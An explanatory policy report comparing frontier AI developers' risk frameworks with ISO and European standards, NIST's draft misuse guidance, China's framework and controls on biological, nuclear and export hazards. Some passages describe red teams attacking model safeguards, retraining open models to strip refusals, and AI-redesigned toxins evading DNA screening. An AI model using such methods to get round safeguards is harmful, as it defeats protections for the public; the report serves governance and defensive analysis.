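European standards writers focus on harm to other people. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* summarises their draft standard as a process for managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *AI Risk Management*, the entry for the same draft from the German standards institute DIN, adds that the standard isn't meant for managing the risks that organisations face, which is the purpose of ISO 31000.

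### How five company frameworks compared with the standards

The comparison by Ziosi and colleagues, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in October 2025, goes through the risk process step by step. It covers the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta had in force that year. The researchers chose these because they were among the most established, and did not mean the choice as a judgement of quality. Several of the 23 authors work for organisations that specialise in standards, which may have made them more sympathetic to the standards, though they criticise both the standards and the company frameworks.

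ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 make top management accountable for managing risk and oversight bodies responsible for supervising it. The companies divided these responsibilities less consistently. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer who made the final decision on some safeguards with the chief executive, then shared plans with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Microsoft gave the role to executive officers, and Google gave it to a council. Some of this variation may reflect differences in their businesses, since frontier AI is the main product at Anthropic and OpenAI but one of many at the other three. Senior managers usually had some part in the decisions. However, most of the frameworks included little or nothing about resources, and a safety officer needs staff and computing time to use decision-making authority effectively.

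The companies went further than the standards in two ways. Microsoft and Anthropic provided for reporting serious incidents, which the two general risk standards and Guide 51 do not explicitly address. OpenAI's framework included third-party evaluations and stress tests, which risk management standards rarely include. Both practices matter more for AI than for most products, because a developer's own tests may miss abilities that outsiders later find.

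ISO/IEC 23894 tells an organisation to set risk criteria by deciding how it will measure likelihood and consequences, how it will combine them into a level of risk, and how it will treat several risks that occur together. The companies used capability thresholds instead and seldom explained why they had set them where they did. Anthropic's analogy to biosafety levels was one of the clearest explanations.

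Ziosi and colleagues also found it unclear whether the same tier meant the same amount of risk for different dangers. Anthropic's framework had a level called CBRN-4 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another called AI R&D-4 for automated research, but a reader had no way to check whether the matching numbers meant equal risk. Without a common scale, a company can't tell whether it is putting too much effort into one danger and too little into another.

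The standards tell an organisation to begin with the system's intended purpose and the setting in which people will use it. This is difficult for a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose or setting. A developer can describe how its own staff use the model, and it can learn about outside uses from contracts and from monitoring after release, but much of the information about outside uses arrives after the decision it should inform.

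The standards provide a method for identifying risks but no list of them. ISO 31000 tells organisations to look at sources of risk, possible events and the effects on different groups of people. The companies mostly listed risks without giving a method for finding them. Anthropic and Google mainly analysed dangers they had already chosen. Meta came closer to an open-ended search, using threat modelling (working out how particular attackers might use a model) and workshops with outside experts.

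OpenAI's published criteria for its Tracked Categories required a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Criteria like these keep the work manageable, but requiring a risk to be measurable is in tension with the standards. ISO 31000 treats poor measurement as something to record and take into account, while OpenAI's criteria make it a reason to exclude the risk.

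Companies also tended to count only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already possible without it. OpenAI did so explicitly and Microsoft implicitly. This is narrower than the definition of risk in either standard, and the result depends on what is counted as already possible.

More specialised standards describe techniques for finding hazards. In fault tree analysis, engineers start with an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if, say, a flow were too high or ran backwards. Researchers have done little to establish how well these methods work for frontier AI. The companies relied on red-teaming, but often didn't make clear whether they were using it to find new risks or to test safeguards against known ones.

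The company frameworks had more practical detail on risk analysis than Guide 51. Anthropic began with a quick assessment and did a fuller one if the results warranted it. Microsoft looked for early signs of a dangerous capability and investigated further if it found them. Guide 51 has detailed instructions but no comparable initial check. Google also gave models supporting software during tests, so that the results would reflect what users were likely to build.

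Under the standards, the analysis also ends with an estimate of risk. The companies did not make clear how they turned test scores into such an estimate or combined results from different methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did consider how well existing safeguards worked, which is part of the analysis under ISO 31000.

ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer reuse the risk analysis of a similar medical device only after systematically working out how the differences between the two could affect hazards. The same rule would be useful for AI, because a model with a similar general score to an earlier one could still be much better at one dangerous task. AI companies already take this kind of shortcut. Meta used comparable models to decide which tests to run, and Anthropic skipped the fuller assessment for models that weren't notably more capable than earlier ones. Neither company made clear whether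 it had checked the differences as ISO 14971 requires.

Under the standards, risk evaluation means comparing a risk with the criteria, which can lead to several outcomes, including more analysis or no action. Meta tied its thresholds to three options: stop development, don't release, or release. This is less flexible than the standards but leaves less room for argument when a deadline is close. Guide 51 requires the comparison both before and after treatment, so that choosing the safeguards and approving the release remain separate decisions. Microsoft compared twice, but most of the other companies didn't. The companies rarely described what information the decision-makers looked at, although they may have recorded it internally.

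For risk treatment, the standards require an organisation to justify its choice of measures, plan how to carry them out, test whether they work, and add more if the residual risk is still too high. The companies listed many measures that ISO/IEC 23894 lacks, such as misuse filters and staged release, in which a small group gets the model first. OpenAI was unusual in explaining how it would select safeguards and judge whether they were enough. Meta assessed residual risk before deployment, and Microsoft weighed it against the model's benefits.

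The comparison predates the 2026 revisions, so it doesn't describe current policies. Anthropic has since added outside review of its Risk Reports, and OpenAI has begun using safety cases. These changes address two of the gaps that Ziosi and colleagues identified, but they don't by themselves provide an estimate of likelihood and severity.

### Standards in preparation

ISO is revising ISO 31000, its general risk management standard. It received the proposal for a new edition on 30 November 2023 (ISO, 2023) and recorded the close of comments on a committee draft on 1 March 2026. In August, the responsible committee still listed the 2018 edition in ISO's *Strategic Business Plan* (2026).

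The most advanced work aimed specifically at AI regulation is European. CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's recognised standards organisations, set up a joint committee on AI in 2021. At the European Commission's request, the committee is writing *harmonised standards*, which the Commission's *General FAQ* describes as translations of legal requirements into technical specifications. A company that follows them may presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements of the AI Act, according to the Council of the EU's *Complying with AI Act requirements* (2025). Companies therefore have a strong reason to adopt these standards, even though they are formally voluntary.

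The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). It covers risk management throughout an AI system's life, from identifying hazards to monitoring whether the controls work. A companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, is further along. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) listed its formal approval stage as closed on 11 June and its publication as planned for 4 August, but didn't yet list it as harmonised.

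These standards are for "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes tools for screening job applicants. The AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. A developer could use the process in prEN 18228 for a frontier model, but it wouldn't be presumed to have met its duties for general-purpose models as a result. ISO/IEC 23894 has a similar limitation, since the existing AI risk standards predate general-purpose AI, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

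Three frontier developers have proposed creating an AI standards body themselves. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a body that would test the most powerful systems before release and get most of its money from industry (Deutscher, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

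The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing unnamed sources, reported later that month that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027 under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the authority is planned to support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, define how voluntary commitments should work in practice, and set qualifications for independent auditors. The working group was still debating whether the authority should run its own tests alongside the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some members thought the center had too few resources.

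Several of these functions match gaps in the ISO standards, especially incident reporting and outside testing. The weak point is enforcement. The companies modeled the new authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. But US law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the new authority would have. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled inside the Trump administration. Without federal oversight, a developer that disliked a ruling could presumably leave.

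Another difficulty is that the new authority would begin with only three members, all competitors, whereas ISO says its risk management committee has 62 participating members, which represent national standards bodies. The head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the plan by 李, says that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them once their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that open-model developers would have little part in writing those standards.

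Joint rules among competitors may also break antitrust law. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and slow their improvement. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 has them meet regularly to establish standards. The Center suggests that the accord could work as an informal waiver, but a court might disagree.

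The Appia Foundation has a broader membership and a more modest aim. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source technology, launched it on 17 June with 13 named members, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Siemens and Mastercard. Appia plans to turn existing standards, such as those of ISO and IEC, into criteria that an assessor can check. It also wants to let companies reuse each other's evidence. If a model's developer has shown that the model meets the relevant criteria, a firm that builds a product on it wouldn't have to repeat the work.

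Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* illustrates the idea with a recruitment tool. One company develops the language model, another adapts it to evaluate candidates, a contractor connects it to the personnel system, and the employer configures it. If a rejected applicant asks for an explanation, each must be able to account for its own part. Reusing evidence is riskier for dual-use capabilities because a company that retrains a model can weaken the model's refusals, which would invalidate the developer's evidence about them.

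Clubic also points out that Appia's founders will have to follow the rules they write, and that the founders include an insurer and two assessment firms with a commercial interest in certification. Appia plans to publish its specifications and set up an advisory council with members from universities, governments and civil society.

### Can sector profiles make standards specific and fast enough?

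Critics say standards are too abstract and too slow for frontier AI. An instruction to identify sources of risk does not help a biologist decide which laboratory skills to test for. The revision of ISO 31000 took 27 months to get from the proposal to the close of comments on a draft. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework a few weeks after that proposal and replaced it long before the comments closed.

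The usual reply is that a *sector profile*, a document that adapts a general process to one field, can supply the details that the general standard leaves out, much as ISO 14971 does for medical devices. A profile for biological misuse could list the skills a weapon-maker would need, specify the tests and define what evidence would count as a pass. The general standard would still set out who is accountable and what they must record. Ziosi and colleagues recommend a combination of this sort, with the companies' thresholds, triggers and safeguards placed within the structure of the standards.

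This is a good answer to the criticism that the process is too abstract. A profile could draw on the company frameworks, which already contain much of the technical material.

Profiles help less with speed, because people still have to agree on them. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that AI standards could skip the formal vote if the earlier round of consultation went well. Comments from that round would wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), which describes the measure as exceptional and temporary. A standard produced this way arrives sooner but may contain faults that someone has already pointed out. That may be a reasonable trade for AI, since a slower standard could describe models that nobody uses any more.

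A profile could also set a limit on acceptable risk, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures, but its drafters would have to agree on one. According to DIN, the European draft prEN 18228 requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had written its criteria in advance and kept to them, even if those criteria allowed far more risk than the public would tolerate.

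## How government guidance measures the risk of misuse

The US government has drafted something close to a sector profile for deliberate misuse. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) adds descriptions of attackers, types of test and some arithmetic to the general steps of risk management.

One reason for a public agency to write this advice is that government agencies know more than companies about likely attackers, and some of what they know is secret. A developer can find out whether its model helps people grow viruses, but it knows much less about who wants to use a virus as a weapon, what equipment they have or how past attempts went. NIST therefore suggests that developers assess what a model can do while agencies supply profiles of likely attackers.

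Advice is also quicker to revise than law. NIST published its first draft in July 2024, received comments from more than 70 experts, and released a much longer second draft six months later. Because the advice is voluntary, it can include unproven methods, and a company can drop any it finds useless.

NIST's guidance is voluntary, but SIIA (2024), a trade association for nearly 400 software and information companies, pointed out that legislators had begun to write it into law, as in Colorado. The association feared that regulators would one day require practices that nobody yet knows how to carry out.

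### The general framework behind it

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is for any organisation that builds or uses AI, has four functions. *Govern* means deciding who is responsible and setting policies. *Map* means working out how people will use a system and what could go wrong, *Measure* means testing and analysing those risks, and *Manage* means deciding which to treat and how. The last three roughly match the steps from risk identification to risk treatment, and Govern supports all three.

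The Generative AI Profile, a companion document, adapts the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST finalised it on 26 July 2024, according to Akin's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). It addresses help with weapons alongside different problems, such as invented facts and breaches of privacy, so it can't cover any of them in depth.

AI 800-1 is narrower but much more detailed. It covers only deliberate misuse, and leaves accidents and bias to other guidance. But it does cover the use of models to make sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented, which most company frameworks leave to other policies.

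### Seven objectives

The second draft has seven objectives and 20 practices. Each practice comes with recommendations and a list of records that would show whether a developer had followed it.

| Objective | Practices |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Forecast the model's capabilities; describe possible attackers and their methods; assess the likelihood and impact of each threat |
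| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | Match expected capabilities to safeguards; make a plan with resources and timelines |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary | Assess the risk from theft or intrusion; maintain enough security to prevent it |
| 4. Measure misuse risk | Test the relevant capabilities; have a red team attack the safeguards |
| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployment | Add safeguards in proportion to the risk; assess the residual risk; choose how to release the model |
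| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | Look for misuse; respond to incidents; set up reporting channels; protect outside researchers; pay bounties for flaws |
| 7. Disclose risk management practices | Publish transparency reports; share methods with other organisations; report incidents |

Before a model exists, its developer forecasts its abilities by studying *proxy models*, which are similar models already in use. The developer then writes *threat profiles*, each of which describes an attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, and the tasks where the model would help. For example, a ransomware gang might choose a target, send a convincing email, break in, spread through the network and encrypt the files. A model that writes excellent emails adds little risk if the gang already writes good ones.

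For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. NIST also suggests comparing earlier estimates with what proxy models did after release. A developer that kept records of both could learn how accurate its estimates were.

Under the second objective, the developer decides which safeguards each expected capability will need, explains why they would be adequate, and plans what to do if tests later show they aren't. The developer can weigh costs and benefits, and it judges the risk against its own tolerance.

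The third objective includes the firmest recommendation in the draft. If a model is safe only as long as nobody steals it, a developer should build it only after sufficiently reducing the risk of theft. If the developer learns that this risk has grown, it should adjust or halt development. It should also guard against theft by its own staff, for instance by requiring two people to approve access to the model's weights.

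Developers can measure the risk by starting with quick automated tests and moving to slower, more precise ones if the results are worrying or unclear. Testers should get the best performance they can from the model and allow for attackers who have more time or money. The same applies to the red team that attacks the safeguards. If it has fewer resources than a real attacker, the developer can compensate by giving it extra access or an easier task.

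A substitute task must be no harder than the real crime. If a red team fails at a harder task, the developer learns very little, because an attacker might still be able to commit the crime.

NIST advises developers to leave a *margin of safety* before release between the estimated risk and the risk they expect in the real world. For example, if a red team needs 40 hours to get past the safeguards, the developer might plan as if attackers will need ten, since attackers will share tricks and build better tools after release. The margin should be larger when the harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain. If the remaining risk is still too high, the developer can delay or restrict the release.

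NIST advises developers to watch for misuse after release, practise their response to urgent incidents, and promise not to sue or ban researchers who look for flaws in good faith. It also advises them to publish regular reports on their tests and safeguards. SIIA objected that detailed reports could guide attackers and expose companies to lawsuits. NIST answered that developers should publish as much as they can without creating a danger or making a safeguard useless, but it leaves them to decide how much that is.

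### How to calculate marginal risk

AI 800-1 covers only marginal risk, which NIST defines as the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces. The baseline for marginal risk includes the tools attackers already have, such as existing AI models.

The risk a model adds depends on the attacker. A professional laboratory may already be able to make a known pathogen, so access to the model hardly changes its chances of success. The same model could help an amateur much more. The baseline, meaning what attackers can do without the model, also rises whenever another company releases a stronger one, so a series of small marginal risks can add up to a large total.

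NIST's appendix on cyberattacks includes a worked method for common crimes. The developer starts with the harm that a type of attack already causes, then estimates how far the model would increase it through:

- *automation*, which lets each attacker attempt more attacks;
- *attainment*, which makes each attempt more likely to succeed; and
- *accessibility*, which lets more people attempt attacks.

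Suppose a model automates a task that takes 20% of an attacker's time. An attack that took ten hours now takes eight, so the attacker can carry out five in the time four used to take. Attacks rise by 25%, so the marginal risk is 0.25 times the baseline. If these attacks currently cost $2 billion a year, the model would add $500 million.

If the model also raised the success rate by 10% and the number of attackers by 20%, and the three effects were independent, harm would rise to 1.25 × 1.10 × 1.20 = 1.65 times the baseline.

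NIST warns that each extra target may be harder to break into than the last, which would make the increase in successful attacks smaller. But cheaper attacks may attract more criminals, which would make it larger.

For rare disasters, the developer multiplies the impact by the increase in probability. If a power grid attack would cost $100 billion and a model raises its yearly probability from 1% to 1.1%, the marginal risk is $100 million a year. If the probability rises to 2%, the marginal risk is $1 billion a year. The developer may have no good way to choose between 1.1% and 2%. NIST suggests combining independent expert estimates and studying past attacks.

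This still goes further than the company frameworks, which rarely explain how companies use test results to estimate risk. Even a poor estimate lets other people see its assumptions and argue with them.

### What different tests can prove

A separate appendix classifies tests by how closely they resemble the real misuse. In descending order of similarity, a developer could use:

1. a close match, such as an authorised attempt to break into a real computer system;
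2. a safe substitute, such as making a harmless biological agent with similar properties to a dangerous one;
3. one step of the misuse, such as a difficult laboratory procedure;
4. a task that needs similar skills, such as ordinary biological research; or
5. an easier task, such as finding security flaws in a few lines of code.

Easy tests are useful mainly when a model fails them. A model that can't find a flaw in ten lines of code probably can't find one in an operating system, but the developer learns little about the harder task if the model succeeds. NIST noted in January 2025 that the best models already often matched human experts on the easier biology tasks, so developers could no longer get much reassurance from those tasks.

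The appendix on chemical and biological misuse divides the barriers that attackers face into technical, operational and motivational ones. A model can readily help with a technical barrier, such as a failed experiment. It can't remove an operational barrier by supplying a laboratory, though it might suggest a way to manage with less equipment. It could also affect motivation by making a difficult project seem feasible. Overcoming one barrier may not be enough, so a high score on laboratory questions doesn't necessarily mean that the risk of misuse is high.

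Uplift studies measure the risk of misuse more directly by comparing people who have access to the model with people who don't. The groups need to be large enough to rule out a worrying effect, and participants should match the attackers in the threat profile. They should also get several attempts, since people often improve after an initial failure. NIST recommends looking closely at the best performers as well as the average. The average would barely change if one novice in a hundred learned to do something dangerous and the rest gained nothing.

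A cheaper method is to compare a new model with one that researchers have already studied in a laboratory. In NIST's example, model A gave people enough help to synthesise a virus, and model B scores much lower on questions about laboratory problems. The lower score is weak evidence that model B's risk is manageable, because a model can be much less capable than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. The comparison would be more convincing if model A had turned out to be harmless.

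The biological appendix also sorts capabilities by how their legitimate uses compare with their potential for misuse. Summarising the literature has many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse, so basic identity checks and monitoring may be enough. Laboratory assistance is more dangerous but still valuable, so a developer may need to ask users to prove that they belong to an institution. Help with spreading a harmful agent has very few legitimate uses, so a developer may restrict it tightly.

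Cyber capabilities are easier to test directly, because a model can attack a realistic network without harming anyone. Testers also use capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a computer to find hidden text. These puzzles are smaller and neater than real systems, so NIST recommends them mainly for comparing models with each other or with human experts. Solutions to many are online, so a model may have seen them in training.

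Cyber misuse is harder to block because an attacker's request to find a software flaw looks much like one from the software's owner. One option is to give verified defenders access first. NIST cautions that defenders are often slow to install patches and that many old systems can no longer receive them. A head start of a few weeks would do little to protect those systems.

### Open models and the supply chain

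A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up several of these safeguards. It can't close a user's account, withdraw the model or stop others from removing the model's refusals. NIST recommends that the developer consider a period of online access first, to see how people use the model before making an irreversible decision. The developer can also use training methods that make safeguards harder to remove, and work with hosting platforms to deal with versions altered for misuse.

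NIST said it supported both open and closed models and had revised the second draft of its guidelines to apply to open models in proportion to their risk. The guidelines' focus on marginal risk may also help open developers, because an open model adds less risk if equally capable ones are already available.

The second draft also has advice for other organisations in the supply chain. Cloud companies can protect the weights they store, hosting platforms can ban harmful uses in their terms of service, and app stores can look for misuse in the products they distribute. A company that builds a product on someone else's model inherits some of that model's risks, and its own choices can increase or reduce them.

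### What the critics changed

The main dispute was over thresholds. The first draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) told developers to identify a level of misuse risk they considered unacceptable and to set a threshold for each threat profile. In comments on the draft, under the same title, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI replied that risk estimates were still too unreliable to use in deciding whether to release a model. They preferred capability thresholds because developers can test for them more reliably. They thought risk thresholds should mainly help developers decide where to set capability thresholds.

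In the second draft, NIST removed the instruction to set an unacceptable level of risk. Developers now match expected capabilities to safeguards, which resembles what Schuett and colleagues wanted, but the draft also lacks an instruction to fix capability thresholds in advance. Developers still have to record that a release was within their risk tolerance. A company could therefore follow the guidelines and state its tolerance only after seeing the test results. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) listed risk thresholds first among five changes the center still wanted.

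Schuett and colleagues also found the definition of a dual-use foundation model too vague. They estimated that developers had released at least 180 models that met its criteria for training method and size, though they thought few if any of these posed a serious risk. They suggested that NIST specify some models that were clearly covered, such as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and expect more from their developers. NIST did not change the definition.

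They had more success with smaller suggestions, such as adding physical security to the plans for protecting a model. They also asked for safety cases for the most capable models. The second draft includes parts of a safety case, such as evidence that safeguards are adequate, but doesn't ask developers to combine them into one argument.

NIST accepted more of the industry's main requests. SIIA had asked it to focus on marginal risk, distinguish between degrees of openness, cover the whole supply chain and admit the limits of current measurement. The second draft does all of these to some extent, and NIST acknowledges in a footnote that some objectives may be difficult to achieve fully with current science. The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

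The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, called the second draft a marked improvement and welcomed its advice on weighing a model's benefits against its risks. CDT still wanted three changes. It said developers should consult independent experts, including social scientists, because employees have an interest in the outcome. It wanted NIST to explain the purpose of each document it recommends, so that developers produce documents people can use. It also wanted more on privacy, which the draft mentions only briefly, because monitoring for misuse can mean reading people's conversations. CDT pointed to methods that show a developer only anonymous, combined data.

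### An unfinished document

NIST doesn't appear to have answered those requests, because no final version seems to have followed. It released the second draft on 15 January 2025, and five days later Trump revoked the executive order that had required the guidelines. The consultation closed on 15 March, the last date in the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*. The draft is still a useful technical reference, but a company can't claim to follow a finished government guideline on misuse.

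The US AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that wrote this guidance, has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to AI Era's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* (2026), an unsigned online guide, the center began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 that covers the security of AI agents and how they work with one another. The guide also says that the original Risk Management Framework was still current in April, although the government planned to revise it.

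### China's broader approach

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the country's cybersecurity standards committee released in September 2025, is also guidance rather than law. It covers a much wider range of risks than AI 800-1, including technical faults in models, effects on employment and social order, and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

The two documents also differ in how they grade risk. The Chinese framework considers how capable a system is, and where and how widely people use it. NIST starts with a particular attacker and considers how much the model would help them. The Chinese method suits a system that millions of people rely on, such as one that manages hospital records. But the number of users is a poor guide to weapons risk, because one capable user may be enough to cause harm.

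NIST addresses most of its advice to the company that first develops a model, with shorter notes for everyone else. The Chinese framework gives a larger role to the organisations that deploy AI and the people who use it. This larger role makes sense for risks that depend on where the AI is used, but a hospital or a school can do little about a model's knowledge of pathogens.

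## How governments control other dual-use technologies

Governments regulate work with plutonium or Ebola through *hazard control*, in which the state names a dangerous item or activity, grades it and fixes the safeguards for each grade. A laboratory must meet those safeguards or give up the work. An AI developer that follows NIST's guidance on misuse, by contrast, judges its model against its own tolerance for risk.

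One argument for hazard control is that a company grading its own product loses money when it picks a high grade, so it is tempted to pick a lower one, most of all just before a launch. A common scale also stops companies from gaining an advantage by being lax, because those with equally dangerous products have to pay for the same safeguards. And a government can use secret intelligence about attackers to set the grades without sharing it with every company.

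In September 2026, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and more than a dozen other groups asked Senate leaders to have the government, instead of AI companies, set binding safety standards. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they argued that the public and lawmakers cannot tell whether companies keep their own safety commitments. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wants the government to regulate frontier models as it does nuclear weapons and airplanes (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*).

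The main schemes that an AI regulator could copy work as follows.

| Scheme | Trigger | Duty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Sending a listed item, or related software or know-how, abroad | Get a licence first | National licensing authorities |
| US oversight of dangerous biological research | Holding a listed pathogen or toxin; planning a federally funded experiment that could make a pathogen more dangerous | Register, vet staff and accept inspections; submit the experiment for review | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture; agencies that fund research |
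| DNA synthesis screening | An order for synthetic DNA | Check the sequence and the customer | In the US, funding agencies, through their power over buyers |
| Biosafety levels | Laboratory work with microbes | Use containment that suits the organism and the procedure | The institution, and the agencies that fund or register it |
| Nuclear hazard categories | The amount of radioactive material in a US Department of Energy facility | Write a safety analysis and get it approved | The Department of Energy |

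### Export controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 member states agree on lists of military and dual-use goods, and each member writes the lists into its own law. The entries mostly define goods by properties an official can measure. Under the EU's export rules, Regulation 2021/821, a company needs a licence to send certain fermenters (tanks for growing microbes) outside the EU if they hold 20 litres or more.

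No list of controlled items covers everything, so the EU regulation also has a catch-all clause. If a national authority tells an exporter that an unlisted item may be destined for a weapon of mass destruction, the exporter needs a licence to export it. Similarly, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did for some Nvidia chips in 2022.

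In January 2025 the bureau added model weights to the US list. A company would have needed a licence to send a model's weights to many countries if training had used more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's reporting rule. Published weights were exempt. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule, which it considered too burdensome. Officials can still use export law against an AI developer, as they did when they shut down Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026.

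Wassenaar's members decide by consensus, which is a serious weakness because Russia is a member and can block changes. The group has struggled to update its lists since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and some governments now add controls without waiting for agreement. Since November 2025, the EU's own list has included quantum computers and chip-making equipment that Wassenaar's members had not agreed to control. China doesn't belong to the arrangement.

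Software causes a different problem, because controls aimed at attackers can also restrict defensive work. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls on tools for building and running "intrusion software", programs that get past a computer's defences. Security researchers objected that the wording could require a licence for ordinary defensive work, such as sending details of a flaw to a colleague abroad. In 2017, the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response. AI developers face the same problem with cyber capabilities.

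Export controls are also aimed at foreign recipients, so they do little about a domestic criminal who uses a domestic model.

### Dangerous biological research

The United States controls both possession of dangerous organisms and some experiments with them. A laboratory must register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture before it can hold a "select agent", such as the Ebola virus or the bacterium that causes anthrax. The FBI checks the staff who will have access, and inspectors visit the laboratory. Breaking these rules can be a crime.

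The controls on experiments are weaker because they work through research funding. A federal policy published in May 2024 required scientists to say in advance whether their work might, for example, make a pathogen spread more easily or resist a vaccine. If so, their institution reviewed the experiment and the funding agency had to approve a plan to reduce the risk.

Biden wanted to extend this approach to biological research done on computers. RAND's *The White House's Big Vision of AI Safety* (2024) describes an October 2024 memorandum that gave officials 540 days to write guidance on such research, drawing on the May policy. But on 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, Trump ordered a replacement and paused federal funding for the most dangerous experiments. His deadline for the replacement passed in September 2025 without one, leaving laboratories with a pause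 and no settled rule to follow it.

The known gap in federal review of experiments is privately funded research. In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside was an unlicensed private laboratory with containers labelled as holding pathogens. The lab took no federal research grants, so the agencies that review experiments had no reason to know about it.

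### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who can't obtain a dangerous virus might try to build it from synthetic DNA, which companies make to order. Many of these companies compare each order with a database of pathogen and toxin genes. If an order matches, an employee checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA, and the company can refuse the sale or contact the authorities.

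Biden's 2023 order on AI called for a federal framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, which followed in 2024. It required anyone spending federal research money to buy from a supplier that attested to screening its orders. Trump's order of May 2025 required a revised framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. In July 2025, his administration's AI Action Plan called for enforcement in place of the suppliers' own attestations. At the start of 2026, no federal law required every US supplier to screen orders. The European Commission had proposed a legal duty to screen in the EU in December 2025, as part of its Biotech Act.

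A buyer without federal money can still split an order among several companies, use a benchtop machine to make short pieces of DNA, or look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

AI has added another way to evade the screening of DNA orders. Screening software looks for sequences that resemble known ones, but an AI protein-design tool can rewrite a toxin so that its sequence no longer resembles the original and the toxin may still work. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their partners reported in *Science* that some screening programs missed many such redesigns of 72 proteins of concern. After an update, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to function. The researchers didn't make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

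### Biosafety levels and nuclear hazard categories

Anthropic modeled its early AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, which depend on both the organism and the procedure, so whoever runs a laboratory has to assess both. A US laboratory can usually test blood samples for HIV at level 2, but needs level 3 to grow the virus in large, concentrated amounts.

The CDC and the National Institutes of Health define biosafety levels in a manual that is officially advisory. Laboratories have to follow it when a funding agency makes it a condition of a grant or when select agent inspectors expect to see it in their safety plans. Privately funded work with organisms that are not on the select agent list can fall outside both requirements.

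The Department of Energy assigns nuclear facilities to hazard categories largely by calculation. Operators compare the amount of each radioactive material in a building with a table of threshold quantities. Category 3 means that an accident could do significant harm only in the immediate area, category 2 that it could affect the wider site, and category 1 that it could affect people outside. The operator then analyses possible accidents in as much detail as the category calls for, and the department must approve the analysis before work begins.

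Under this scheme, the department owns the facilities whose safety it approves, so it is not an independent regulator. A separate federal board reviews the defence sites, but it can only make recommendations.

### A hazard scale for AI

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short policy paper that circulated in Washington in November, would apply this model to AI developers. The paper is a three-part outline without bill text, and it lists no author or sponsor.

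The first is a common scale of hazard levels for AI models, with safeguards for each level, based on the nuclear categories and biosafety levels. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the scale, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

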